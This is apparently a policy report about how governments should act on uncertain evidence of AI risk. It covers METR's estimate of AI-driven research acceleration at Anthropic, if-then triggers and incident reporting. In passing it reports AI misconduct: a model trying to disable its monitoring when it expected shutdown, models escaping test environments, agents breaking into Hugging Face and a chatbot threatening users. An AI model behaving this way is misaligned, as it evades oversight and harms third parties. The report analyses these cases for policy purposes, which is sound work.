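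The study also allowed a comparison of Anthropic's public and private risk reports, which outsiders could not have made. In the public report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had significantly sped up its research but said it had not doubled the pace. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below a factor of two, which Anthropic considered more likely too high than too low, though it thought aTfactor above two was plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. It thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

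No available measurement can distinguish 1.97 from 2, so if a company's commitments depend on which side of 2 the figure falls, the decision rests on the company's judgement. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day as the study, agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but said the models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold already. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, writing that Anthropic's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" appeared to have been crossed by the time of the study.

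### Reasons to doubt the estimate

Anthropic was behind its rivals for part of the earlier period. Naam argues that much of its later acceleration came from catching up, which is easier than discovering new methods. METR acknowledges that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary pace afterwards look like a speed-up. A few more models should help settle this, because catching up ends once a company reaches the frontier and a slope that stayed steep from then on would need another explanation.

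The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whose analysis Naam cites, find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration. METR's finding about training compute does not by itself contradict theirs, since a company can also spend more on staff, data and experiments. Imas and Garicano's analysis does not establish how much AI contributed.

The index also consists mainly of tasks a computer can mark, so it may exaggerate progress on other kinds of work. METR considers this possible, but says its estimate could also be too low because some growth rates have risen further in recent months and AECI has at times grown more slowly than models' effects in the real world.

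Earlier forecasts make the result more surprising. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the trend, suggested that AI would probably double the speed of companies' research once models had time horizons of about six months, which at the current pace would be in early 2028. METR's estimate for Anthropic comes more than a year sooner, when the best measured horizon was still in hours. Assistance may speed up research long before models can complete long projects alone, or AECI may overstate the acceleration, and the public evidence is consistent with both explanations.

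According to thezvi, a simple extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their successors without human help, less than a year away. He accepts that the estimates could be wrong or that bottlenecks could appear. Caution seems right, because the extrapolation assumes that a change seen over one year at one company will continue, and that the estimate of 1.9 is about right, though the same data are also consistent with 1.1. METR concludes that there is a significant risk of even faster acceleration.

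### What officials would need to see

METR could study Anthropic only because Anthropic invited it, and no comparable outside study covers OpenAI or Google. In October 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposed making disclosure mandatory. A primer AISI published on 30 November discusses the evidence governments need.

Judging by the data METR used, a useful disclosure would include benchmark scores for internal models and the dates when staff began to use them, so that officials could calculate the slope without waiting for a release. It would also include figures for staff, experiment compute and training compute. These would help officials separate AI's contribution from the effects of hiring and spending, which is the main point in dispute between METR and its critics. Finally, it would include spending on AI agents and records of what agents did without help,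 which would show whether AI was moving from assisting researchers to replacing them.

Companies could file all this confidentially, which would largely address McCandlish's concern about rivals. The companies would also have to run some of the same benchmarks, so that officials could compare one company's slope with another's.

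## How much evidence justifies action

METR estimated Anthropic's speed-up at about 2, but even with unusual access to the company's data, it would not have been surprised if the true figure was 1.3 or 3. Officials who receive a finding this uncertain have to decide whether to act on it or wait for a better one.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the general problem the "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities change quickly, while evidence about their effects takes time to collect and assess. Policymakers who act too early may entrench ineffective or even harmful measures. If they wait for conclusive evidence, society may be exposed to serious damage. The 2025 edition, which Bommasani and colleagues quote, gave a stronger warning that waiting could "even make mitigation impossible" if capabilities jumped suddenly.

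Some people would wait for demonstrated harm before acting. Others would take precautions wherever harm might be irreversible, or start with rules meant mainly to produce evidence.

### The case for waiting

Rules written before anyone understands a technology often aim at the wrong thing. For example, the compute threshold for biological models in the 2023 US executive order covered a model with no clear extra risk and left out others with biological abilities. Bad rules can also last, because companies that have paid to comply and the auditors they hire may want to keep them. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, the US federal government has opposed state laws because it worried that overregulation would discourage AI development.

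In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) quote several people who take this view, then argue against it. When Governor Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in 2024, he said the state's approach must rest on empirical evidence. The Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that estimates of the probability of catastrophe from very advanced AI are not meaningful, because no past data exist to calibrate them. Martin Casado, a venture capitalist, would keep the existing rules until researchers understand AI's marginal risk, the danger it adds to that of existing computer systems. Bommasani and colleagues also want policymakers to focus on marginal risk. This test is sensible, because AI-generated instructions that a novice could already find with a search engine do little to justify a new law.

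Some kinds of rules are harder to remove than others, though. Trump revoked the 2023 executive order on his first day back in office, while a statute stays in force until a legislature repeals it or a court strikes it down. A legislature worried about entrenchment could give a law an expiry date.

A clean record is also weak evidence of safety when failures are rare and severe. Casper and colleagues point out that the space shuttle Challenger had nine successful launches before it exploded in 1986. Even if every launch had a 10% chance of disaster, the chance of nine successes in a row would be 39%.

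### The case for precaution

A government can repeal a precaution that proves unnecessary, but nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded its parameters. Bommasani and colleagues argue that prediction counts as evidence too, since we can know a nuclear weapon would do enormous harm without watching one explode. They also describe a missed chance to build security into the early internet. Researchers were documenting computer crime in the 1970s, but policymakers dealt with incidents one at a time. In 1988 a student released a program meant to count the machines on the network, and it compromised 5–10% of them within a day. The weaknesses remained when the internet became commercial, and by then they were much harder to fix.

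An obvious objection is that almost any technology could lead to disaster in some story, and that delay does irreversible harm too, for example to patients who miss a new treatment. Precaution therefore needs a limit. In the simplest case, a measure is worth taking if:

probability of danger > cost of the measure ÷ (loss if the danger is real × share of that loss the measure prevents)

The precaution in the earlier example cost 15 units and averted a loss of 100, so it was worth taking if the probability of the loss was above 15%. If it prevented only half the loss, the probability would have to exceed 30%. A reporting duty that cost 0.1 and prevented 5% of the loss would be worthwhile above 2%. So the evidence officials need before acting on AI depends on the measure. They need more for a costly measure than for a cheap one, and more for one that may not work, which is the soundest part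 of the case for waiting.

As Narayanan and Kapoor could point out, nobody knows what probability to put into the formula. But officials who do nothing are still making a judgement about it. If they reject the 15-unit precaution because it costs too much, they are acting as if the probability were below 15%.

Some developers have already accepted this reasoning in biology. In 2025 several of them, including Anthropic with Claude Opus 4, released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help novices make biological weapons. This places the burden of proof on the people who say a model is safe, which is reasonable if the safeguard has fairly few drawbacks. Requiring proof of harmlessness before any release would be much harsher, because a test that finds no dangerous ability does not prove there is none.

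### Who controls the evidence

Casper and colleagues argue that requiring strong evidence before acting favours whoever controls the evidence, which in frontier AI mostly means the developers. A company can delay regulation by not studying a risk or by not publishing what it finds. Their example is Bing Chat, an assistant Microsoft launched in February 2023 that sometimes threatened users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause.

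Companies may also avoid creating evidence. Lawyers commonly warn engineers against putting dangers in writing, because an opposing attorney could use what they write in court. Casper and colleagues would require developers to document risks and let courts compare developers' records, so that a company could no longer protect itself by writing nothing down.

Some gaps in the evidence arise without anyone acting in bad faith. Researchers can easily test whether a model insults an ethnic group, but subtler bias in its choice of words is harder to find and persists after training has removed the insults. There is no data on harms that have never happened. In addition, many of the researchers work for the AI industry. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were all among the 20 organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2023.

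The tobacco industry is the standard example of how an industry can misuse calls for more evidence. In 1954, according to Bommasani and colleagues, cigarette manufacturers paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty, while research they funded privately confirmed the danger. This doesn't show that AI companies are doing the same. Bommasani and colleagues decline to equate the two industries' motives, and OpenAI's support for compulsory audits in Illinois doesn't fit the tobacco pattern. But companies' control over the evidence still matters, because even honest companies have less reason to publish a worrying result if doing so would bring regulation.

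### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive regulation, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is process regulation. They argue that thin evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive regulation, but is a reason to introduce process regulation sooner.

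They list 15 process rules for AI, including model registration, records of computing use, outside risk assessments, whistleblower protection and incident reporting. By their February 2025 assessment, the EU had fully adopted nine and partly adopted five, while Britain and Canada had each adopted one by setting up a public AI institute. American states have since enacted several.

They respond to the complaint that the rules would burden developers by saying that the largest ones have already promised to do much of this voluntarily. They also argue that reporting would lead to restrictions, as critics fear, only if the information persuaded policymakers to impose them. This second argument works for a plain reporting duty, but less well for a registry that bans unregistered models.

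The distinction between process and substance can also be unclear. A duty to document how a company would shut down a model is process, while a power to order the shutdown is substantive. A duty to have a model assessed is also process, but if the law requires models to pass the assessment, it bans those that fail.

Casper and colleagues direct much of their criticism at a 2024 online article, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, whose 17 authors included Bommasani. They call its proposed milestones unworkably vague and say that five of the 17 had not disclosed ties to companies. But the article asked for a "high evidentiary standard" only for "highly committal policy", and its critics accept that limited understanding can justify postponing substantive rules. The two groups seem to disagree mostly about what to do first. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research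 Priorities*, which summarizes where AI researchers around the world agree, says that more reporting by developers would greatly help researchers in their work on risks.

### Trust but verify

Bommasani and colleagues call their version of this approach "trust but verify". The state should rely on developers' expertise, since they know their models best, and require them to publish how they assess and reduce risks. Somebody independent should also check, because developers have commercial reasons to look safe. Disclosure alone may not be enough. ExxonMobil's researchers, for example, projected global warming fairly accurately while the company told the public that such projections were speculative. Bommasani and colleagues think outside assessment could have given policymakers better evidence, though nobody can know whether they would have used it.

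California's SB 53 puts the idea into practice. Scott Singer and colleagues' *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 guide to implementing such laws, describes SB 53 as a way to ease the evidence dilemma by producing evidence for later laws. It says California still has to strengthen its system for evaluating models, make sure the government learns enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. The guide doesn't audit results, so it doesn't show whether companies' disclosures have improved any decision. One of its writers has since joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI, which suggests that it is hard to keep expertise in this field separate from the industry.

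*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that California's SB 53 has no systematic way to check compliance and leaves the state's attorney general to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and his own suspicions. Two laws that Newsom signed in September 2026 fill part of the gap. One requires AI auditors to register with the state from 2029, and the other sets up a voluntary class of state-approved verifiers. Neither requires a developer to commission an audit, as Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains. Newsom has since brought some of the deadlines forward by about a year.

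Auditors may also be lenient with developers whose cooperation they need. Rif Saurous of METR told a state Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The state's November recommendations include having officials assign auditors to companies, which would reduce this pressure.

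Those recommendations go well beyond producing evidence and would let the state order an emergency shutdown and cap the use of AI to design its own successors, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 two years earlier for lack of empirical evidence, and he now cited dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments. Alondra Nelson, who co-wrote the 2024 article calling for a high standard of evidence, was one of the experts who advised on the recommendations.

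People who favour waiting can say the process worked as it should, because the evidence came before a catastrophe and the governor responded to it. But the first incidents could have been much worse, and the recommendations are still only proposals to a legislature that returns on 7 December.

### What each kind of evidence can support

Different kinds of evidence justify different actions. The case for the proposed shutdown power rests mostly on incidents that have already happened. The case for the proposed cap on AI research automation rests more on trends and expert judgement, because nobody has yet seen AI develop its successors without human help.

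| Kind of evidence | Example | What it can support | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed harm | Scams that use cloned voices | Rules against that harm | Dangers without precedent |
| Experiment | OpenAI's o1 tried to disable its monitoring in 5% of tests in which it expected to be shut down | Safeguards and further tests, because the behaviour is possible | How often it happens in ordinary use |
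| Trend | Growth in METR's time horizons | Early preparation | Whether the trend will last, or at what level danger begins |
| Theory | Predictions of a nuclear weapon's effects | Action before any harm, if the theory has been reliable | Much about AI, whose science is immature |
| Analogy | Tobacco companies' hidden research | Choosing what to check | How likely an AI danger is |
| Expert judgement | Forecasts of when AI might cause harm on the scale of a society | Priorities and cheap precautions | A reliable probability when experts disagree |

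In 2025, some experts thought such harm was decades away and others thought it could come within months, according to Bommasani and colleagues. An official could reasonably fund more testing because of that disagreement, but would need more evidence to stop a company from training a model.

Evidence is stronger when different kinds agree. In 2025, AI-enabled hacking was still categorized as "unclear but growing". Laboratory tests had shown that models could find software flaws, capability trends were rising, and in 2026 models attacked real services. Scaling laws predict a model's loss well, but no theory predicts its danger nearly as reliably. The case for limiting AI research automation therefore depends heavily on a short trend at one company.

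### Agreeing on a response in advance

People who disagree about when a danger will arrive can still agree on what to do if it does. Such agreements, often called if-then commitments, specify a measurement, a level that triggers action, and a response. Someone who thinks the danger is decades away can accept one fairly easily, because they don't expect the trigger to be met for a long time.

Some developers publish safety frameworks built on such triggers. Google has a trigger for models that could significantly help with major cyberattacks, cutting the cost or resources needed at least tenfold. It also has an earlier warning level, which Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed in 2025. Google said then that revisions over the next few months might reach the more dangerous level. A trigger only at that level would have left no time to prepare.

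How early the trigger has to be depends on how fast the capability grows and how long the response takes. If growth is steady:

trigger level = dangerous level ÷ 2^(response time ÷ doubling time)

If the response takes 12 months and the capability doubles every four months, the capability will double three times before the response is ready, so the trigger must be set at one eighth of the dangerous level. For example, if officials decided that a time horizon of 160 hours (about a month of full-time work) would be dangerous, the trigger would be 20 hours.

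| Time needed to respond | Trigger if the horizon doubles every 7 months | Every 4 months | Every 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 88 hours | 57 hours | 20 hours |
| 12 months | 49 hours | 20 hours | 2.5 hours |
| 24 months | 15 hours | 2.5 hours | 2 minutes |

The response time has to include the time it takes to notice. If officials test every three months, a model could pass the trigger just after a test and go unnoticed until the next one. If they also need a month to confirm the result, a 12-month response would take up to 16 months, and the trigger would have to be set at one sixteenth of the dangerous level, or 10 hours.

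New laws take even longer. In September 2024, Newsom asked for the advice that became the California Report, and SB 53 took effect about 15 months later. A capability that doubles every four months grows about 13-fold in that time. The EU adopted its AI Act in June 2024 but could not fine developers of general-purpose models until August 2026, 26 months later. At that rate, the capability would grow 90-fold. A trigger that only starts the drafting of a law would have to be set so low that few legislators would take it seriously. It makes more sense to pass the law first and have the trigger activate existing powers.

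The best argument for acting now on AI research automation is that there may be little time left. In *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, Wiblin wants limits in place within three to six months, or nine at the most, because he thinks full automation might become possible by the summer of 2027. His dates depend on an uncertain extrapolation, but if he is even roughly right, a legislature that waited for the trend to become clear would pass its law too late.

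### What measurement error does to the margin

Suppose the trigger is set at one eighth of the dangerous level and a test understates the model's ability by a factor of 2.3, about as much as a consistent error in METR's human task times might shift its time-horizon estimates. When the reading reaches one eighth, the model's true ability will already be more than a quarter of the dangerous level, and officials will have about seven months left instead of 12. If progress has also sped up, so that the capability doubles every three months instead of four, they will have just over five.

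To keep the full 12 months despite such an understatement, assuming the original pace, they would have to set the trigger 2.3 times lower, at about one eighteenth of the dangerous level. But if the test instead overstated the model's ability by the same factor, this lower trigger would start the response nearly 10 months earlier than necessary, which is a serious drawback when the response is expensive. There is still some reason to prefer the lower trigger, because a capability score is best read as a lower limit.

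Uncertainty about the dangerous level can matter even more. If the danger began at 40 hours rather than 160, a 20-hour trigger would give only four months' warning. Better tests of the model would not correct this mistake, which is about what a model with that ability could do in the world.

Governments could manage these errors by using several triggers. An early trigger could lead to more frequent testing and better security, which do little harm if the alarm is false. Only a later trigger, based on better evidence, would limit training or deployment. Casper and colleagues similarly defend compute thresholds for process rules, since a wrong threshold would mean unnecessary paperwork for some companies.

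### Who may move a trigger

A trigger is of little use if those who would have to respond can raise it once a model reaches it. Developers set the triggers in their own frameworks and usually judge whether a model has met them, so they can interpret a result in their own favor when it is as close to the threshold as Anthropic's 1.97 was to two.

Triggers sometimes need to be changed. The original level may have been a guess, or society may have become better at coping with the capability. The legislature could keep the power to change them, but it might take a year to correct an obvious mistake. An agency would be faster, though companies would lobby it hardest when a model was close to the trigger.

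A workable arrangement might let an agency lower a trigger quickly but raise it only after publishing its reasons and hearing from experts whom the developers do not pay. If a model met the trigger in the meantime, the agreed response would still start, but the agency could end it early if evidence showed a false alarm.

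## How technical findings reach officials

A trigger agreed in advance works only if someone tells the people who must respond that a model has reached it. According to Sexton, the officials who received the warning in the Fable 5 case had not been involved in the government's own tests. Technical findings can reach officials by at least eight routes, each controlled by different people.

### Eight routes

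| Route | Who controls it | What it tends to lose or distort |
|---|---|---|
| Government institute | Officials, within the access that developers grant | Findings that stay inside one department |
| Classified briefing | Security agencies and the company that supplies the material | Criticism from outsiders |
| Legislative hearing | The committee's leaders | Detail and qualifications |
| Expert panel or synthesis report | Whoever appoints the experts, and the staff who support them | Recent results and minority views |
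| Seconded specialist | The specialist's employer and the host office | Findings that would embarrass either |
| Company lobbying | The company | Evidence against the company's position |
| Think tank | Its staff and funders | Evidence against its preferred remedy |
| Press | Editors and their sources | Slow trends and undramatic results |

Government institutes have the closest access to the models. According to NIST, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by 5 May 2026, including some of unreleased models. Developers often gave it versions with few or no safeguards, so that testers could see what a model could do when it did not refuse. Experts from other agencies can join the tests and comment through the TRAINS Taskforce. But developers choose whether to take part, and a finding known to an agency's experts may never reach the agency's head.

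Secrecy lets a company show officials things it would not publish, but it also excludes many of the people who might spot a mistake. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the White House finished its voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but did not release it. Outside researchers therefore could not point out any badly designed tests. An official who doubts a classified briefing can discuss it only with other people who have clearance.

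Hearings are usually public, and witnesses can contradict one another. At one hearing, METR's Rif Saurous told California senators about the soft pressure on auditors, which the companies were unlikely to bring up themselves. But the committee's leaders largely decide who speaks and when, and a witness with five minutes will leave out most of the caveats.

Expert panels weigh many studies together, which protects officials from relying on one odd result, but the process is slow. If a report takes a year to prepare and models' time horizons double every four months, the longest horizon will have grown eightfold by publication. Officials also may not read the report. *Barriers and facilitators to uptake of systematic reviews by policy makers*, which covers health officials and managers, lists information overload, dense layout, inaccessible language and a failure to relate the evidence to policy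 as barriers. Support staff also matter. *Scientific Advisory Committees at the World Health Organization* describes the WHO's staff as intermediaries who help scientists reach a consensus and then present it to decision-makers.

A specialist on loan to a government office from their employer can answer questions that reports don't cover. In early interview studies, health officials suggested this kind of personal contact more often than any other improvement. But it might also promote selective use of evidence, according to a 2002 review of 24 such studies, summarised in *Individual and institutional capacity-building for evidence-informed health policy-making in Iran*. An official can ask a friendly expert for only the convenient findings, and a specialist who expects to return to a job at an AI developer has a reason not to offend it.

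Company lobbyists know things that nobody outside their company does, and they decide how much to tell officials. Think tanks usually pair a finding with a recommendation, as IFP and Third Way did when they cited CAISI's small budget to argue for a larger one. Journalists reach officials who would never read an evaluation, but an AI system escaping is more newsworthy than one passing its tests.

### How officials use research in other fields

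In 1979 the American policy scholar Carol Weiss described seven ways of thinking about the use of research, which AcaWiki's *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization* summarises:

1. Knowledge-driven: a discovery leads to an application, which people then adopt.
2. Problem-solving: officials agree on a goal and use research to choose the means.
3. Interactive: researchers, journalists, interest groups and politicians all contribute to making sense of a problem.
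4. Political: people who have already taken sides use research as ammunition.
5. Tactical: an agency commissions research to deflect criticism or gain prestige, whatever the findings.
6. Enlightenment: ideas from research gradually change how people think about a problem.
7. Intellectual enterprise: research and policy influence each other, and both follow the fashions of their time.

People who ask whether evidence affects policy usually have problem-solving in mind, where research helps officials make a specific decision. Weiss thought this seldom happened because so much has to go right. There must be a definite decision, people with the authority to make it, an issue that information can help resolve, and someone who identifies what information is needed. The research must then fit the circumstances, give a clear and well-supported answer, arrive while officials are still deciding, and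 make sense to them without offending strong political interests. If each of these eight conditions held 80% of the time, independently of the others, all eight would hold only 17% of the time.

Weiss argued in 1977 that officials use research more to understand a problem than to find a solution. Carrie Conaway, who has spent her career connecting research and policy, thinks this kind of use is probably far more common than direct use. But Weiss recognised that wrong ideas can also spread this way, and that sensational findings can push aside important work.

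*Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (Cash et al., 2003) argues that information has to be credible, relevant and legitimate at the same time to be usable. An earlier working paper, *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (Cash, Clark et al., 2002), defines the terms. Information is credible if its audience finds it scientifically plausible and technically adequate. It is relevant, or "salient", if it bears on a choice the audience faces and arrives at the right time. It is legitimate if the audience believes that the process that produced it was fair and took different interests into account.

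An assessment can fail if it seriously lacks any one of these qualities. The governments that were supposed to use the Global Biodiversity Assessment had little interest in its questions and largely ignored it. In the early years of the UN's climate panel, participants from developing countries questioned the lack of scientists from such countries. Improving one quality can also damage another. If officials help choose the questions, the answers will be more relevant, but critics may suspect political influence. METR's study of Anthropic had a similar problem, because the access that made it informative came with redactions, which made the study harder to trust.

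*Volcano alert level systems* reports that the 2003 paper drew on more than 30 case studies. An official can learn from case studies why a particular report failed, but not how much more likely a credible report is to succeed.

*A systematic review of barriers to and facilitators of the use* (Oliver, Innvar and colleagues, 2014) covered 145 studies of how policymakers use evidence, mostly in health. Poor access to research was reported as a barrier in 63 of them, unclear, irrelevant or unreliable findings in 54, and poor timing or lack of opportunity in 42. Another factor, collaboration, was reported as a help in 49. These counts don't measure how much difference each factor made. Most of the studies recorded people's perceptions or experiences. Only 14 reported documentary proof of how officials used evidence, and 11 reported direct observation.

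### Two studies of what officials did

Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, measured what officials did after learning about research. Their larger experiment involved 1,818 Brazilian mayors who attended a convention in 2016. The researchers invited 881 of them, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session about letters that remind people to pay their taxes. About 38% of those invited came. Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who did not know which mayors had been invited asked the municipalities whether they sent such letters.

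In the control group, 31.7% adopted the policy. Attending the session raised the probability of adoption by 10.3 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from just below zero to about 21 points. Averaged over everyone invited, including those who did not attend, the gain was about four points. This is good evidence that a short briefing can increase adoption of a policy that is cheap, simple and not obviously controversial. Hjort and colleagues could not rule out that recommending the policy without the research would have worked as well.

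In their other experiment, 764 municipal officials saw results from studies of early childhood programmes. On average, the officials moved towards the findings, though about a quarter did not change their minds. They gave larger studies more weight, but not nearly enough. A study 38 times as large as another should have received 38 times the weight relative to what the officials already believed, but they gave it only about five times the weight.

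*Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2023) studied governments that had helped to produce the evidence. Thirty US cities had run 73 randomised trials of small changes to letters and emails, such as simpler wording in a demand for an unpaid fine. The cities later adopted the tested version in 27% of cases. They adopted 25% of the versions that appeared to do harm, 25% of those with a positive but statistically insignificant effect, and 30% of those with a clear benefit.

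Whether the city had been sending some version of the message before the trial mattered much more. Cities adopted the change in 14 of 21 cases (67%) when they had, but in only 6 of 52 (12%) when the trial introduced a new message. Researchers and specialists who predicted the results had expected a gap of 11 percentage points, not 55. Nobody had assigned new and existing messages at random, so the two groups of trials may have differed in other ways, but the gap was just as large between trials in the same city. When asked what would help most, city staff chose priority from their leaders and ranked stronger evidence near the bottom. Adopting every effective change would have improved the cities' results by an average of 2.7 percentage points, but the actual improvement was about 0.9 points.

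The study was about government letters, which are very different from frontier AI. It is still a reason to tie AI measurements to decisions officials already make, such as whether to buy a model or license an export, instead of sending them a new report and hoping someone acts on it.

Hardly any comparable research exists on officials who deal with AI. There appears to be no published trial that briefed some of them on a model's test results and compared their actions with those of officials who weren't briefed. Such a trial would be hard to run. If researchers invited half of the 535 members of the US Congress to a briefing, and attendance and effects were the same as in Brazil, the expected difference between the two halves would be about four percentage points. The standard error would be about as large, so the trial could easily miss a real effect. Most of the existing evidence comes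 from tracing individual episodes.

### From Mythos to the June order

Gold (2026) recounts in *Trump signs executive order asking for access to new AI models* that the Trump administration took a largely hands-off approach to AI until Anthropic unveiled Mythos. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws that a program's makers do not yet know about) in major operating systems and web browsers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Anthropic gave selected companies and governments access to the model so they could prepare their defences.

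On 5 May, CAISI made agreements with three more developers, adding to those OpenAI and Anthropic had made in August 2024. MeriTalk reported that CAISI had since renegotiated the earlier agreements to fit the new administration's priorities. By early June, the announcement of the May agreements had disappeared from the Commerce Department's website, and the coverage does not explain why.

Meanwhile, officials were drafting an executive order. An early draft would have required review before release, and a May draft that CNN saw allowed 90 days for it. Industry sources told CNN that many AI companies preferred a shorter review. The Treasury consulted banks.

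Trump called off the signing hours before the ceremony, when some invited executives were already on their way. He said he disliked parts of the order and did not want to weaken America's position in the AI competition with China. CNN dates the cancellation to 20 May, while iTnews' *Trump administration to ask US AI firms to voluntarily submit models*, which draws on Reuters, gives 21 May. On 1 June a meeting of senior advisers and cabinet officials helped push through a new version, and Trump signed it the next day.

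### From Hugging Face to demands for reporting

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Bommasani and colleagues had already recommended incident reporting in 2025, California's law had required it since January, and the AI Incident Reporting Act had reached Congress in June. The break-in drew attention to a gap these measures were meant to fill.

The federal response took months. Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. It demanded immediate reporting after Anthropic disclosed its models' visa applications, and by 17 October it was considering making reporting compulsory. Unlike the earlier attack on a platform used by AI developers everywhere, the visa applications involved the government's own systems, though they seem minor by comparison.

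California's recommendations and the outline of a new FRONTIER Act followed in November, but Congress had still not passed a reporting requirement by early December.

### The veto of SB 1047

On 29 September 2024, Governor Newsom vetoed California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, which OpenAI and other companies had opposed. In his veto message, he asked for rules based on empirical evidence and objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models when smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous. The bill's supporters could cite forecasts and laboratory results, but no disaster.

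Newsom's point about small models was reasonable, because compute is a poor guide to specialised models. But a year later he signed SB 53, whose main duties also apply only to very large models, so the objection cannot have been decisive.

Between the veto and the later law, Newsom asked experts for the advice that became the California Report. A politician who commissions a study after a controversial veto may be using research tactically, in Weiss's sense, to answer critics. The study was probably more than a tactic, because a law followed, although that law required much less of companies than the vetoed bill.

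### Evidence, events or political interest

| Outcome | Evidence | Visible event | Political interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto of SB 1047, September 2024 | Forecasts and laboratory results | No disaster of the kind the bill addressed | Opposition from leading AI companies |
| June order, 2026 | Thousands of software flaws that Mythos had found | A demonstration, not an attack | Security concerns, competition with China, companies' preference for a short review |
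| Demands for incident reporting, autumn 2026 | Proposals that already existed | The Hugging Face break-in and the visa applications | Federal opposition to state AI laws, but growing pressure to act |

Evidence explains the subject and timing of the June order fairly well. The administration changed course after Mythos, and the order dealt with cyberattacks, the danger Mythos had made obvious. But CAISI's earlier evaluations had not led to such an order. They may have found nothing as alarming, though outsiders cannot check because CAISI has published few of the results. The Mythos findings were also unusually easy to verify. A software company could confirm a flaw in its own product, so officials did not have to rely on Anthropic's word.

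The June order shows that a government can act before a disaster. The events of the autumn show that a visible incident can make an existing proposal seem urgent but does not guarantee a law.

Political interest explains the form of the order better than its timing. Between the drafts and the signing, a compulsory review became voluntary and 90 days became 30. Trump's concern about China and the companies' wish for speed both favoured a lighter order, so it is hard to say which mattered more. Company pressure cannot explain everything, though. The order explicitly ruled out a compulsory scheme. Yet at about the time of the signing, OpenAI published a paper calling for compulsory CAISI testing of the most powerful models before release, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*.

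Three cases are too few to establish a pattern, and "political interest" is vague enough to fit almost any outcome in hindsight. At most, the cases suggest that evidence or an incident can get a problem onto the agenda, while political interests have more influence on how much the resulting rule requires.

### When the developer supplies the evidence

Anthropic built Mythos, publicised its abilities and was preparing to sell it more widely. In the week before the June order, the company said all its customers would have the model within weeks. Anthropic was therefore both warning officials about a danger and advertising a product when it presented its findings.

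This does not make the findings false, and the flaws could be checked. A company's claim that its model cannot do something is much harder to check. The company also chooses which results to bring to officials, who may never hear about tests that went badly or that nobody ran.

Evidence from another company can help officials, but that company may have its own interests. The concern about Fable 5 reportedly came from Amazon, which is outside Anthropic but not disinterested, because it also develops AI models. Officials still needed someone to test the claim before acting on it.

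The government's power over companies can also distort evidence. Shortly before Anthropic released the Mythos preview, the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk after a dispute over safeguards on its models in classified military systems. Anthropic sued to overturn the designation, but still worked with the White House on the June order and praised the result. The order lets officials help choose which outside partners get a model early. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that this could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration. A company that fears retaliation may praise a policy it dislikes or withhold an unwelcome finding.

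### Whether warnings serve incumbents

Critics suspect that large developers play up the dangers of AI to get rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. The Decoder said OpenAI's request for stricter rules probably reflected both real safety concerns and business interests. It argued that compulsory reviews would favour large, well-funded companies and might shut cheap Chinese open models, such as DeepSeek's, out of the American market.

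Fixed costs are the main reason to worry that reviews would burden small developers most. If a review cost $5 million, it would add 1% to the cost of a $500 million model and 50% to the cost of a $10 million one. Exempting small developers, as California does, avoids much of this problem. But exemptions are harder to justify when a rule targets dangerous abilities, because a cheap model may have them too.

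The companies' record is mixed. Many wanted a shorter federal review, and OpenAI opposed earlier state bills before endorsing the one in Illinois. A company that wanted regulation mainly to burden its rivals would have had less reason to oppose those bills. But a company might well start to support regulation once it was large enough to bear the cost more easily than its competitors.

A company's warning can be self-serving and still true. Officials can have someone outside the company test the factual claim, and separately ask who would bear the burden of the rule the company proposes. OpenAI's paper called for independent audits and whistleblower protection, which would expose OpenAI to more scrutiny. Compulsory testing before release, however, would probably burden smaller competitors more than OpenAI.

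## How to present technical evidence for a decision

An official with a checked finding still has to work out what to do about it. In *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers' Sensitivity to Program Impact*, Toma and Bell (2022) asked high-ranking US federal employees which of ten obstacles, such as lack of time or funding, kept them from using evidence. The most common answers were being unsure how to turn evidence into action and having difficulty interpreting what evidence-based recommendations implied.

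### What the official has to settle

Anyone presenting a technical finding can do some of this work beforehand by answering five questions:

1. Which decision does the finding bear on?
2. By when must somebody decide?
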